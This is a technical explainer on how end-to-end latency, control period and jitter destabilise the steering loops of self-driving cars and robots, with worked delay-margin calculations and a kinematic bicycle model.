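# How delay in the control loop degrades the steering of autonomous vehicles and robots

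## The steering loop and where its delays come from

A self-driving car steers by feedback. Its sensors measure the car's position relative to the road, a controller converts the difference between that position and the intended path into a steering command, a motor turns the front wheels, and the sensors measure the result. Engineers call this a closed loop or control loop, and drones, delivery robots and robot arms use the same principle with other actuators. Every pass around the loop takes time, so each steering command responds to conditions that have already changed. A small delay makes the car correct a little late, but a large one can cause its corrections to push it away from the path, making it weave.

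In a growing number of vehicles, a neural network acts as the controller. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, describe an end-to-end driving network as a single network that produces control outputs directly from raw sensor data, unlike older designs, which chain separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Some networks output a path for the next few seconds instead of control outputs, and a conventional controller follows it.

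Most of these networks learn by imitation. Developers record an expert driver, usually a person, and train the network to match what the driver did. In behavioural cloning, the network learns to match each camera image with the command the driver gave at that same moment. *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving* (Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild, 2023) calls this the dominant method of the preceding decade.

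### One camera frame, from shutter to tyre

Delay begins while the camera sensor is still recording a frame. The sensor gathers light during the exposure and then reads out its pixels, in many cameras row by row. Each row of such a "rolling shutter" image has its own timestamp, as *Rolling Shutter Camera Self-Calibration* (2026) explains. At 30 frames per second the readout can last up to 33 ms, so the top of the image can be up to 33 ms older than the bottom.

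Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, timed the rest of the chain on a model car. A small camera board on the car streams images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, the network runs there, and the commands return by radio. They stamped 528 frames at every stage:

| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
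| Camera to desktop computer | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| Decoding the image | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Waiting for the network's next run | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Inference | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Command back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 |
| Car's controller to motor signal | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Whole chain | 59.5 | 118.7 |

Running the network accounts for about 4% of the median total delay. That total leaves out exposure and readout, because the capture timestamp is recorded after them. When the team pointed the camera at a millisecond clock on a screen, they measured 65 ms for the first stage instead of 27 ms. The difference includes the screen's own delay, so exposure and readout add at most 38 ms.

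With a large network, the proportions can reverse. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran several published driving networks on a full-size electric van. For DriveVA, which has five billion parameters, 0.12 s passed between the camera read and the start of inference, inference took 1.03 s, and decoding, preprocessing and publishing took another 0.34 s. The median total was 1.50 s. LTF, a far smaller network, needed only 0.06 s for inference on the same van, but its plans appeared 0.77 s after the exposure of the oldest of its three input images, mainly because 0.63 s passed before the last image arrived. A faster processor would therefore greatly reduce DriveVA's delay but barely change LTF's.

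Inference time also depends on the computer and what else it is running. ReCogDrive, another of the networks, took 513 ms per plan on a laboratory workstation. On the van's computer, which had the same model of graphics processor, it took 741 ms with the sensors and logging running, and 1,334 ms when the van's display tools were also open.

Planning and communication also add delay when several programs share the work. In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) describe a production driving computer in which one program merged the outputs of several perception networks on a fixed 100 ms cycle. If one input came late, all later steps waited a full extra cycle. They changed the program to run as soon as matching data arrived.

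The steering system then adds two kinds of delay. During dead time nothing happens, whereas with lag the response begins at once but takes time to reach the commanded value. The simulation in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) includes both, with a steering system that smooths out quick commands and 0.27 s of dead time for computation and data transmission. In *Drifting in the Future* (2026), Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues found that the measured steering angle trailed the command by 140 ms on average on a Mercedes-AMG with production actuators. The vehicle adds further delay because tyres build up side force only as they begin to slip sideways, and the body then needs time to turn.

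The model is responsible only for the inference delay and the delay from any preprocessing its input format requires. The other delays would affect any controller on the same vehicle, including a human. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes about 120 ms of a remotely driven car's 500 ms total delay to the camera and about 270 ms to actuation, with the actuation figure estimated by subtraction. The hardware's share of the delay also varies between vehicles. The company comma, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, wrote in its release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* that the time a car takes to reach the commanded sideways acceleration differs between car models and even between cars of the same model. The software therefore estimates this time on each car, and since *openpilot 0.10* it has used the estimate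 in steering.

### Latency, period, jitter and age

End-to-end latency is the time from capturing an observation to the actuator acting on the command computed from it. Inference time is the part spent running the model. Published figures seldom cover the whole end-to-end latency. Huang and colleagues measure until the plan is ready, Saito and colleagues until the planner's output, and Couto and colleagues until the motor signal, so all three omit the mechanical response of the steering.

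Jitter is the variation in latency from one cycle to the next. On the model car, the slowest frame took 308.1 ms, five times the median, and the radio link that carried the commands back was the main cause.

The control period is the time between one new command and the next. It is different from latency, so a system that issues ten commands a second can still take longer than a tenth of a second to react. Suppose that each frame passes through three processing stages of 100 ms each. With pipelining, a new frame can enter the first stage while the previous one is in the second, so the system issues a command every 100 ms, each computed from a frame that is 300 ms old. If each frame instead waits until the previous one has left the last stage, the latency is still 300 ms, but the period is also 300 ms. The timeline below shows the observation age, which is how old the observation behind the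 current command is at a given moment.

| Time (ms) | Pipelined: frame in use, age | One at a time: frame in use, age |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | taken at 0, age 300 | taken at 0, age 300 |
| 390 | taken at 0, age 390 | taken at 0, age 390 |
| 400 | taken at 100, age 300 | taken at 0, age 400 |
| 500 | taken at 200, age 300 | taken at 0, age 500 |
| 590 | taken at 200, age 390 | taken at 0, age 590 |
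| 600 | taken at 300, age 300 | taken at 300, age 300 |

With latency *L* and period *T*, the age of the data behind the current command climbs from *L* to *L* + *T* and drops back when the next command arrives, so it averages *L* + *T*/2. The production computer of Saito and colleagues is pipelined. It works on a 100 ms cycle, but a frame takes 296 ms on average to get from shutter to planner output. DriveVA on the van was not pipelined. It started each plan only on a frame sampled after the previous inference had ended, and plans arrived every 1.5 s, so its latency was also about 1.5 s. The formula gives an average age of 2.25 s, and Huang and colleagues measured a median of 2.26 s.

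*Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) defines two related worst-case measures for real-time software. Data age is the longest time a sensor event influences the system, and reaction time is the longest delay between an event and the last step that depends on it. If a pedestrian steps out just after the shutter closes, the camera doesn't capture them until the next frame, so the first command that accounts for them can come as much as *T* + *L* later.

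The period between commands matters separately from delay. In the simulated drives of *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the same trained network completed 82.1% of its routes' length at 10 commands per second and 94.0% at 20, although the difference in overall driving score was within the spread between runs. Experiments on delay can confound the two. Weng and Yun kept a 50 ms period when they added 50 ms of delay in their simulator, but for added delays of 100, 150 and 200 ms they lengthened the period to match. A failure at those three delays could be partly due to either the delay or the longer period.

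### Delay distance

The delay distance is how far the vehicle travels before a command takes effect, and it equals speed times latency. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 150 ms of latency, it is 4.5 m, about the length of a car.

| Speed | 60 ms | 150 ms | 300 ms | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) | 0.09 m | 0.23 m | 0.45 m | 2.3 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | 3 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.2 m | 3 m | 6 m | 30 m |
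| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1.8 m | 4.5 m | 9 m | 45 m |

The vehicle also turns in the meantime, by an angle equal to its yaw rate (how fast its heading changes) times the latency. A car taking a bend of 50 m radius at 10 m/s has a yaw rate of 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, per second. Its heading changes by 1.7 degrees in 150 ms and by 17 degrees in 1.5 s.

The distance a vehicle travels during the delay explains why a result from one speed does not carry over to another. Couto and colleagues' model car, at 0.15 m/s, covers less than 5 cm in 300 ms, and they do not claim that a faster car would tolerate the same delay. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that driving fast with a small delay and driving slowly with a large one may be very similar tasks, unless wheel slip or actuator delay is significant. That is a reasonable first guess, but travelling the same distance during the delay does not guarantee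 the same stability, which depends on the phase margin and delay margin of the whole loop.

### Command hold and plan tracking

A control loop needs a rule for what to do until the next output arrives. Under command hold, which control engineers call a zero-order hold, it keeps applying the last steering command. The model car does this, but sets its target speed to zero if no new command arrives for 500 ms. Under plan tracking, the network supplies a path, and a fast controller follows the most recent one using fresh measurements of the vehicle's position and speed. The van's controller did this every 10 ms.

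Suppose again that the car reaches the 50 m bend at 10 m/s with a latency of 0.5 s, and that the network always gives the right command for the moment the image was taken. Under command hold, the car drives straight for 5 m and ends up about 25 cm outside its line. With a latency of 1.5 s, it drives straight for 15 m and ends up more than 2 m outside its line, which takes it out of most lanes. A path planned from the same old image already includes the bend, so a controller that has the car's current position will start to turn at the right place.

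Huang and colleagues give a general comparison of how delay affects held commands and plan tracking. If a held acceleration command is wrong by Δ*a*, the vehicle is displaced by ½Δ*a*·*t*² after a time *t*, so a delay ten times as long causes a hundred times the displacement. An error of 1 m/s² moves the car by about 1 cm in 150 ms and by 1.1 m in 1.5 s. Under plan tracking, if the tracking controller makes errors shrink, the extra loss is at most a constant times the amount the plan would have changed during the delay.

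That amount is not always small. On turning frames from recorded city driving, one network's plans shifted by 1.36 m over 500 ms at the point that moved most. Tampuu and colleagues note that a system tracking a plan should correct its place along the path for the car's motion during computation. Otherwise, the whole path sits too far forward by the distance the car travelled during the delay. Plans also run out. Those on the van covered 4 s, after which the controller held its last command. Updating the car's own position also doesn't account for what other people do. If a cyclist swerves after the camera captures the image, neither the old plan nor the old command reflects the swerve.

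### Why accuracy on recorded data does not register delay

In an open-loop test, a network receives images from recorded driving, and the testers compare its outputs with what the driver did. The outputs don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network's commands move a real or simulated vehicle, which changes the next image it receives.

An open-loop score does not measure delay, because it compares the network's output for each image with the driver's action at that moment, however long the network took to compute it. A network that takes two seconds per image scores the same as one that takes two milliseconds if their outputs are the same. The training loss in behavioural cloning also ignores delay, and Tampuu and colleagues add that it ignores how often the network makes decisions. Human drivers turn in early to allow for their own reaction time and the car's, so the recordings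 contain some compensation for the delays of the recorded drive, but not for the computing time of the network that later takes over.

A closed-loop test captures the effect of delay only if the car keeps moving while the network computes, but many simulators pause until the network finishes. *SWIFT* (2026) explains that the standard procedure of Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, waits for each decision before advancing the simulation. Researchers can restore the delay by letting the simulator run during inference or, as *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does, by making the simulated car repeat its previous command for as many frames as inference would take.

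*DriveWLA* (2026) tests a network whose loop took 1.73 s on average on 436 simulated scenarios, both with the simulator paused while the network computed and with it running continuously. The overall driving score fell from 41.47 to 29.40 when the simulator kept running. Route completion and comfort also fell, but the scores for avoiding collisions rose, perhaps because the cars covered less ground.

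## Why delay destabilises a feedback loop

Delay can make a controller enlarge the errors it should reduce, even if every command would have been right at the moment of measurement. The simplest model that shows this has a single error *x*, such as a car's sideways distance from its path, and a controller that reduces the error at a speed proportional to its value τ seconds ago:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

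Here *x*′ is the rate at which the error changes, and the gain *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. With *k* = 1 per second, a measured error of 1 m makes the car move back at 1 m/s. Without delay, the error shrinks exponentially and never changes sign, however large *k* is.

### Late corrections overshoot

Suppose that *k* is 1 per second, the delay is 1 s, and the car is 1 m to the right of its path when the controller starts. The car moves left at 1 m/s and reaches the path after 1 s. The controller is still using the first measurement, an error of 1 m, so the car crosses the path still moving left at 1 m/s. It keeps moving left until 2 s, when the measurement taken on the path arrives, and by then it is 0.5 m to the left of the path. The later swings are smaller and the car settles. With *k* = 2 per second, the car swings 1.5 m to the left and then about 2.1 m to the right, and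 the swings keep growing.

To find where the growth begins, try a solution of the form e^(λ*t*). Substituting it into the equation gives λ = −*k* · e^(−λτ). The real part of λ determines whether the error grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part is the frequency of its oscillation. At the edge of stability the real part is zero, so λ = iω, and the equation splits in two:

- 0 = *k* · cos(ωτ)
- ω = *k* · sin(ωτ)

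The smallest positive solution of the first line is ωτ = π/2. The second then gives ω = *k*, so the edge of stability lies at *k*τ = π/2, or about 1.57. The loop is stable when the delay is close to zero and stays stable until *k*τ reaches this value. At the edge, the oscillation period is 2π/ω, or four times the delay. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the same period for growing roots.

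The error avoids oscillation only if λ can be a real number. Multiplying the equation by τ and writing *z* for λτ gives *z* · e^*z* = −*k*τ. For real *z*, the left side never falls below −1/e, its value at *z* = −1, so a real solution requires *k*τ ≤ 1/e, or about 0.37. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both thresholds with elementary mathematics and notes that the second had appeared in studies of how flies and beetles chase their targets. For a given delay, the error dies away fastest when *k* is set so that *k*τ = 1/e, shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each interval of length τ.

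The error declines steadily when the product of the loop's gain and delay is at most 1/e. Between 1/e and π/2, the error oscillates with shrinking swings, and above π/2 the swings grow (Haskovec, 2020, *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*). The table applies these limits to four delays.

| Delay | Highest *k* without oscillation (per second) | Highest *k* for stability (per second) | Period at the edge of stability |
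|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 6.1 | 26 | 0.24 s |
| 150 ms | 2.5 | 10.5 | 0.6 s |
| 300 ms | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.25 | 1.05 | 6 s |

These numbers don't apply directly to a car, because steering changes the car's heading before its sideways position, which adds more lag.

### Phase margin, crossover frequency and delay margin

To analyse more complicated loops, engineers imagine cutting the loop at one point and sending in a sine wave. The wave passes through the controller, actuator, vehicle and sensors, and returns scaled by a factor called the gain and delayed by a shift called the phase lag. The controller subtracts the error it measures, so a wave that returns half a cycle late (a phase lag of 180°) reinforces the original error instead of cancelling it. If the gain at that frequency is one, the oscillation sustains itself.

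The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the gain equals one, and it measures how fast the controller reacts. The phase margin is how much more phase lag at that frequency would bring the loop to the edge of instability. If the lag at crossover is 135°, the phase margin is 45°.

A pure delay turns sin(ω*t*) into sin(ω*t* − ωτ). The wave keeps its size and gains a phase lag of ωτ radians. Laurent Lessard's course notes *Delay and delay margin* contrast this with ordinary lags, such as a motor that takes time to reach its commanded position. Each simple lag adds at most 90°, however high the frequency, but the phase lag from a delay grows without bound. Since the delay leaves the gain unchanged, it also leaves the crossover frequency unchanged. The loop therefore becomes unstable when the delay's lag at crossover has used up the phase margin:

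delay margin = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency (in radians per second)

A loop with a phase margin of 45°, or 0.785 radians, at a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s has a delay margin of 0.785 / 4 = 0.196 s. If the designer did not account for 100 ms of latency, that latency adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 radians of lag, or 23°, and reduces the phase margin to 22°. The formula also reproduces the result for the delayed first-order equation. That loop has a crossover frequency of *k* and a phase margin of 90°, so its delay margin is π/2 divided by *k*.

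Some loops have a gain of one at several frequencies, called crossovers, for instance because part of the structure vibrates. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) defines the delay margin as the smallest of the delays allowed at these crossovers. A crossover with a larger phase margin can set the limit if its frequency is high enough. For example, a phase margin of 60° at 2 rad/s allows a delay of 524 ms, but 90° at 10 rad/s allows only 157 ms.

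### Command hold adds half a control period

Command hold adds half a control period, *T*/2, to the average observation age. Frequency analysis gives the same delay. Holding the samples of a sine wave turns it into a staircase, and the staircase's component at the original frequency is the same sine wave delayed by *T*/2. Its amplitude is multiplied by sin(ω*T*/2) / (ω*T*/2), which is 0.993 for a 4 rad/s wave and a period of 100 ms.

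In the example loop, a control period of 100 ms therefore adds another 50 ms of delay, which reduces the phase margin by 11.5°. With the 100 ms of latency also counted, the remaining margin is 10.6°, enough for only 46 ms of further delay. Issuing commands more often helps even if latency stays the same. With 300 ms of latency, a loop behaves roughly as if it had 350 ms of continuous delay when its period is 100 ms, and 450 ms when its period is 300 ms.

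The half-period rule works well as long as the loop issues many commands per oscillation. When the crossover frequency is close to half the command rate, sampling also mixes different frequencies, and the exact margin must be calculated for the sampled loop.

### A faster controller tolerates less delay

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that raising the gain raises the crossover frequency, where the same delay causes more phase lag. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, one loop has a phase margin of about 100° at 0.5 rad/s, which gives a delay margin of 3.49 s. Ten times the gain moves crossover to about 5 rad/s and cuts the delay margin to 0.296 s, although the phase margin falls only to 85°. Judged by phase margin alone, the second loop would seem almost as robust as the first.

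The notes also consider a simple stable system that tolerates any gain when there is no delay. With a delay of 0.2 s, it becomes unstable at a gain of about 8.4, and with a delay of 1 s, at about 2.3. An engineer can therefore keep a delayed loop stable by lowering the controller's gain, but the controller then takes longer to correct the effect of a gust of wind or an unexpected bend.

### Performance worsens before stability is lost

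A loop inside its delay margin can still steer badly. At each frequency, the sensitivity is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Feedback removes 90% of a disturbance where the sensitivity is 0.1 and doubles the disturbance where it is 2. At crossover, the sensitivity equals 1 / (2 · sin(phase margin / 2)), so its peak is at least that high. For the example loop, with a phase margin of 45° at 4 rad/s, the peak grows with delay as follows.

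| Extra delay | Remaining phase margin | Amplification of disturbances at 4 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 45° | 1.3 times |
| 50 ms | 34° | 1.7 times |
| 100 ms | 22° | 2.6 times |
| 150 ms | 11° | 5.4 times |
| 190 ms | 1.5° | 39 times |

A car with such a loop would weave with a period of about 1.6 s after each disturbance, more strongly and for longer as the delay grows. Designers therefore stay well away from the stability limit. *The Jitter Margin and Its Application* (Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2004) cites 30° to 45° as the usual minimum for the phase margin. *Adaptive Control* recommends a limit equivalent to a sensitivity peak of 2, or 2.5 at worst. An extra delay of 100 ms uses only half of the example loop's delay margin, but the loop then violates both rules.

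Feedback cannot suppress disturbances at every frequency. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, explains Hendrik Bode's result that, for a stable system and controller with finite bandwidth, the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, is zero. Suppression at some frequencies therefore requires amplification at others. In practice, the amplification has to fit into a limited band, because spreading it thinly over a very wide range would require the loop to respond precisely at frequencies where the model of the hardware is no longer accurate.

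### Systems that are unstable without control

In all the examples so far, a gentle enough controller tolerates almost any delay. That is not possible if the system diverges on its own, like a broomstick balanced on a hand. A small tilt grows as e^(*pt*), where *p*, called an unstable pole, sets the speed of divergence. The controller must react fast enough to stop the fall but slowly enough to tolerate its own delay.

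With proportional control, the error follows *x*′(*t*) = *p* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − τ). Even without delay, the error shrinks only if *k* exceeds *p*. The crossover frequency ω is then √(*k*² − *p*²) and the phase margin is arctan(ω/*p*), so the delay margin is arctan(ω/*p*) / ω. This delay margin is always below 1/*p*, and it comes close to 1/*p* only when *k* is barely larger than *p*.

A controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing can tolerate more delay, but *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that the delay margin for such a system has a fixed limit under any linear time-invariant controller, meaning one whose response scales with its input and never changes over time. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives this limit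 as 2/*p* for one real unstable pole. A controller can come as close to 2/*p* as desired if the system has no other unstable poles and does not first respond in the wrong direction. An initial response in the wrong direction lowers the limit. According to Ringh and colleagues, the exact limit for unstable systems in general is still unknown.

The theorem does not cover every case. Middleton and Miller note that linear controllers that vary periodically over time can achieve any delay margin. The limit also assumes that a single controller must work for every delay from zero up to the margin. A controller designed for one exactly known delay, using a prediction of the system's motion, can in theory stabilise the system at a delay beyond the limit. There is no limit if the system's only unstable poles are at zero. The error in such a system can grow, but not exponentially, as when a car with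 a small heading error moves steadily away from its lane.

For a broomstick with its mass at the tip, *p* = √(gravity / length). A 1 m stick has *p* = 3.1 per second and a delay limit of 0.64 s, and a 0.3 m stick has *p* = 5.7 per second and a delay limit of 0.35 s. These limits are theoretical maximums and make poor design targets. Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to approach the 2/*p* limit may have poor phase and gain margins and is not meant for practical use.

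Stein calculates how much performance a controller loses well before reaching that ceiling. With an unstable pole, the logarithm of the sensitivity adds up to π*p* instead of zero. If a controller can act precisely only up to a frequency Ω and spreads the amplification evenly below it, the sensitivity is e^(π*p*/Ω). Stein puts Ω at 10 to 15 rad/s for a person balancing a stick. At 12 rad/s, the sensitivity is about 2.3 for the 1 m stick and 4.5 for the 0.3 m stick, which is why shorter sticks are harder to balance.

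The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole *p* of up to 6 per second, which made it diverge about as fast as a one-foot stick falls when balanced on end. The theoretical limit on its delay margin was therefore 0.33 s. Its structure and its computers, which issued commands 80 times a second, restricted precise control to frequencies below about Ω = 40 rad/s. Stein calculates that no controller could have reached the 45° phase margin that military standards required, and the best design he found had 35°. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that Ω should be at least ten times *p*.

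### When the delay varies

The delay margin assumes a constant delay, but a varying delay can have very different effects. *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the delay grows by one time step at every step. The output then repeats the first input forever, as when a camera freezes and the controller keeps receiving the same image. This turns a brief signal into a permanent one, which a constant delay cannot do.

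Small variations in timing can destabilise a control loop even when the average timing is acceptable. Schwarzmann and Lunze (2026), in *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter*, simulated a controller with a nominal control period of 100 ms. The loop was stable at a constant period of either 85 ms or 115 ms, but it diverged when the two alternated, although the average was exactly 100 ms. Each period changes the system's errors differently, and one can enlarge an error in a direction that the next enlarges further. This experiment varied the period, not the latency, but it shows why testing each constant value separately is not enough. The first controller was not designed to allow for timing variation. A second, designed to tolerate variation of up to 20%, responded almost as well at a constant period and stayed stable when the periods alternated.

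Kao and Lincoln (2004), in *Simple Stability Criteria for Systems with Time-Varying Delays*, developed a stability test for varying delays that needs only an upper bound on the delay. *Use of upper bound delay estimate in stability analysis* gives the test for a continuous loop. A loop passes if, at every frequency ω, the gain of the closed loop without delay, from the desired value to the actual one, is less than 1 / (maximum delay × ω). For the first-order equation, this guarantees stability if the maximum delay is below 1/*k*, however the delay varies. The limit for a constant delay is 1.57/*k*. Some stable loops fail the test, so the true limit for a varying delay may be above 1/*k*.

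Cervin and colleagues used this work to define the jitter margin. For a given minimum latency *L*, it is the largest variation *J* for which the loop is guaranteed to be stable however the latency varies between *L* and *L* + *J*. In one of their examples, a controller with a 10 ms period tolerates a constant delay of up to 7.8 ms, but if the delay can fall to zero, the guarantee covers variation only up to 3.7 ms. A constant delay of 6 ms is therefore stable, while a delay that varies between 0 and 6 ms is outside the guarantee, even though its average is perhaps 3 ms. Holding back the early commands so that all of them arrive equally late can make a loop safer.

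Engineers can also use the jitter margin to set a deadline for the software. Another of Cervin and colleagues' controllers has a constant delay of 5 ms and a phase margin of 34.9° at 57.9 rad/s. To guarantee the equivalent of a 20° margin, they allow only 1.4 ms of variation, so each command must be ready within 6.4 ms. The guarantee holds only if the software meets every deadline, so it does not cover a system with occasional very slow frames, like Couto and colleagues' model car, unless the upper bound on delay includes those frames. Xu, Cervin and Årzén (2018), in *Jitter-Robust LQG Control and Real-Time Scheduling Co-Design*, make the jitter margin a constraint in the design of the controller itself.

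### Where linear theory stops applying

All these margins assume a linear loop, in which an error twice as large produces a correction twice as large, but real steering systems can turn the wheels only so far and so fast. To follow a sine wave, the steering must reach a peak speed equal to the wave's amplitude times its angular frequency. At 4 rad/s, a swing of 5° to each side requires 20° per second, and a swing of 10° requires 40°. A steering motor limited to 30° per second would follow the first but fall behind on the second, which adds lag when the errors are large.

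In the first-order model, a cap on the correction speed stops an unstable oscillation from growing, and the car ends up weaving steadily from side to side. The cap doesn't protect a system that diverges by itself, because once the actuator reaches its limit, the divergence can grow faster than the actuator can correct it. Stein simulated the X-29's controller with limits on how fast the aircraft's control surfaces could move. The controller handled small commands, but the aircraft diverged under commands only slightly larger than those that first reached the limit. Press reports blamed a similar interaction for the crash of a prototype Saab Gripen fighter in 1989.

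A neural network is also nonlinear, so it has no single gain *k*. The change in its steering command when the car is 10 cm off its path can depend on the road, the light and the other vehicles in view. An engineer can estimate the gain for one situation by shifting the camera image slightly and recording the change in the command, but the resulting delay margin holds only for small errors in that situation. Behavioural cloning does not control this gain directly. Two networks that match recorded drivers equally well can react differently to errors that good drivers rarely make, and so tolerate different delays. Researchers can measure the tolerance by adding delay in a closed-loop test until the vehicle begins to weave, but the result applies only to that network and vehicle, at the speeds and on the roads they tested.

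## How much delay a steered vehicle can tolerate in theory

Steering moves a car sideways only by first changing its heading, so a model of steering needs at least two error variables, position and heading, instead of the one in the first-order equation.

### The kinematic bicycle model

The usual model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, so engineers call it a bicycle model. In its kinematic version, the tyres roll exactly where they point and never slip sideways. Let *y* be the distance of the rear axle from a straight path, θ the angle between the car and the path, *v* the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and ℓ the wheelbase, which is the distance between the axles. For small angles:

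- *y*′ = *v* · θ
- θ′ = *v* · δ / ℓ

The controller steers against both errors, using values that are τ seconds old:

δ(*t*) = −*k*₁ · *y*(*t* − τ) − *k*₂ · θ(*t* − τ)

Here τ is the end-to-end latency plus, under command hold, half a control period. Combining the three equations gives one equation for the sideways position:

*y*″(*t*) = −*a* · *y*′(*t* − τ) − *b* · *y*(*t* − τ), with *a* = *v* · *k*₂ / ℓ and *b* = *v*² · *k*₁ / ℓ

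This describes a weight on a spring with a damper, except that the spring and the damper both react late. The spring's stiffness is *b* and the damping is *a*. If there were no damping, the car would swing around its path at the loop's natural frequency, √*b*. Without delay, any positive *a* and *b* bring the car back to the path.

### The critical delay

Trying a solution of the form e^(λ*t*) gives the characteristic equation, which Voros and Varszegi (2018), in *Lateral Vehicle Control Using Finite Spectrum Assignment*, also derive:

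λ² + (*a*λ + *b*) · e^(−λτ) = 0

At the edge of stability λ = iω, and the equation becomes (*b* + i*a*ω) · e^(−iωτ) = ω². The exponential rotates a complex number without changing its size, so both sides can match only if their sizes agree, which means that *a*²ω² + *b*² = ω⁴. Solving for ω² gives the frequency of the oscillation:

ω² = (*a*² + √(*a*⁴ + 4*b*²)) / 2

The right side is a positive real number, so the rotation by ωτ must also cancel the angle of *b* + i*a*ω. That happens first at the critical delay:

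τ* = arctan(*a*ω/*b*) / ω

This is the delay margin of the steering loop, with arctan(*a*ω/*b*) as the phase margin and ω as the crossover frequency. If the controller ignores the car's sideways position, *b* is zero and the formula reduces to the first-order result, π/(2*a*). If it ignores heading, *a* is zero and so is the critical delay, which means the controller cannot tolerate any delay in this model.

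For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travels at 20 m/s, with *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1 when time is in seconds. The controller turns the front wheels by about 0.4° for each metre the car is off its path. The formula gives ω² = (1.96 + √7.84) / 2 = 2.38, so ω is 1.54 rad/s. The phase margin is arctan(2.16), or 1.14 radians, so the critical delay is 1.14 / 1.54 = 0.74 s. The car travels 14.7 m in that time. At the edge of stability, it would weave from side to side about once every 4 s.

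### A constant critical delay distance

At 40 m/s with the same *k*₁ and *k*₂, *a* doubles and *b* quadruples. The crossover frequency doubles and the phase margin stays the same, so the critical delay halves to 0.37 s. The critical delay distance is again 14.7 m.

| Speed | Steering gains | Natural frequency | Critical delay | Critical delay distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | As in the example | 1 rad/s | 0.74 s | 14.7 m |
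| 40 m/s | Unchanged | 2 rad/s | 0.37 s | 14.7 m |
| 20 m/s | *k*₁ × 9, *k*₂ × 3 | 3 rad/s | 0.25 s | 4.9 m |
| 40 m/s | *k*₁ ÷ 4, *k*₂ ÷ 2 | 1 rad/s | 0.74 s | 29.5 m |

The distance stays constant because, when the equations describe motion per metre travelled instead of per second, speed and delay appear only as their product, *v*τ. *The effects of latency on teleoperated driving maneuvers* (Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a remotely driven car with a wheelbase of 2.73 m. In the simulations, a car at 2.73 m/s with a delay of 0.4 s followed exactly the same track as one at 5.46 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s. This supports the guess by Tampuu and colleagues that fast driving with a small delay resembles slow driving with a large one.

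The constant applies only to fixed steering gains. In the third row of the table, the controller brings the car back three times as fast, and the critical delay drops to a third. In the last row, the controller steers more gently at high speed, and the critical delay returns to 0.74 s. For this level of damping, the critical delay is 0.74 divided by the natural frequency. DriveVA's plans on the electric van had a median age of 2.26 s. With that delay, steering by command hold would have been stable only at natural frequencies below about 0.33 rad/s, at which an undamped swing takes 19 s. The van used plan tracking, so this limit did not apply.

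### The best gains for a known delay

Ji and colleagues calculated that, in the notation above, the error dies away fastest when *a* = 0.461/τ and *b* = 0.079/τ². It then shrinks by a factor of e about every 1.7τ. The example gains are close to these values for a delay of 0.3 s.

Ji and colleagues found that with these gains, the loop stays stable until the delay or the speed reaches 2.52 times its design value. They designed one controller for a delay in which the car travels 0.4 wheelbases. When they raised that distance to one wheelbase, the car oscillated strongly during a lane change, and at 1.4 wheelbases it diverged. For remote driving, they advise halving the speed if the latency doubles.

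Even with the best gains, a vehicle returns to its path slowly if the delay is long. Voros and Varszegi simulated a car at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.5 s that started 3.75 m from its path, about one lane's width. With the most strongly damped gains, the car's distance from the path took 6.4 s to settle below 2% of its starting value.

### Looking ahead

Many vehicles steer towards a point on the path ahead. In pure pursuit, the controller picks the point at a look-ahead distance *d* and steers along the circular arc that leads to it. Murphy (1994), in *Analysis of Robotic Vehicle Steering and Controller Delay*, analysed this method for a military HMMWV truck at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The truck used a camera to follow painted lane markings at up to 90 km/h, and its controller ran 15 cycles per second.

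Near a straight path, pure pursuit is the same control law as before, with *a* = 2*v*/*d* and *b* = 2*v*²/*d*². Inserting these values into the formula for the critical delay gives

τ* = 0.52 · *d* / *v*

The critical delay distance is therefore just over half the look-ahead distance. At 25 m/s with 0.3 s of delay, the controller needs a look-ahead distance of more than 14 m just to remain stable. The worked example corresponds to a look-ahead distance of about 28 m.

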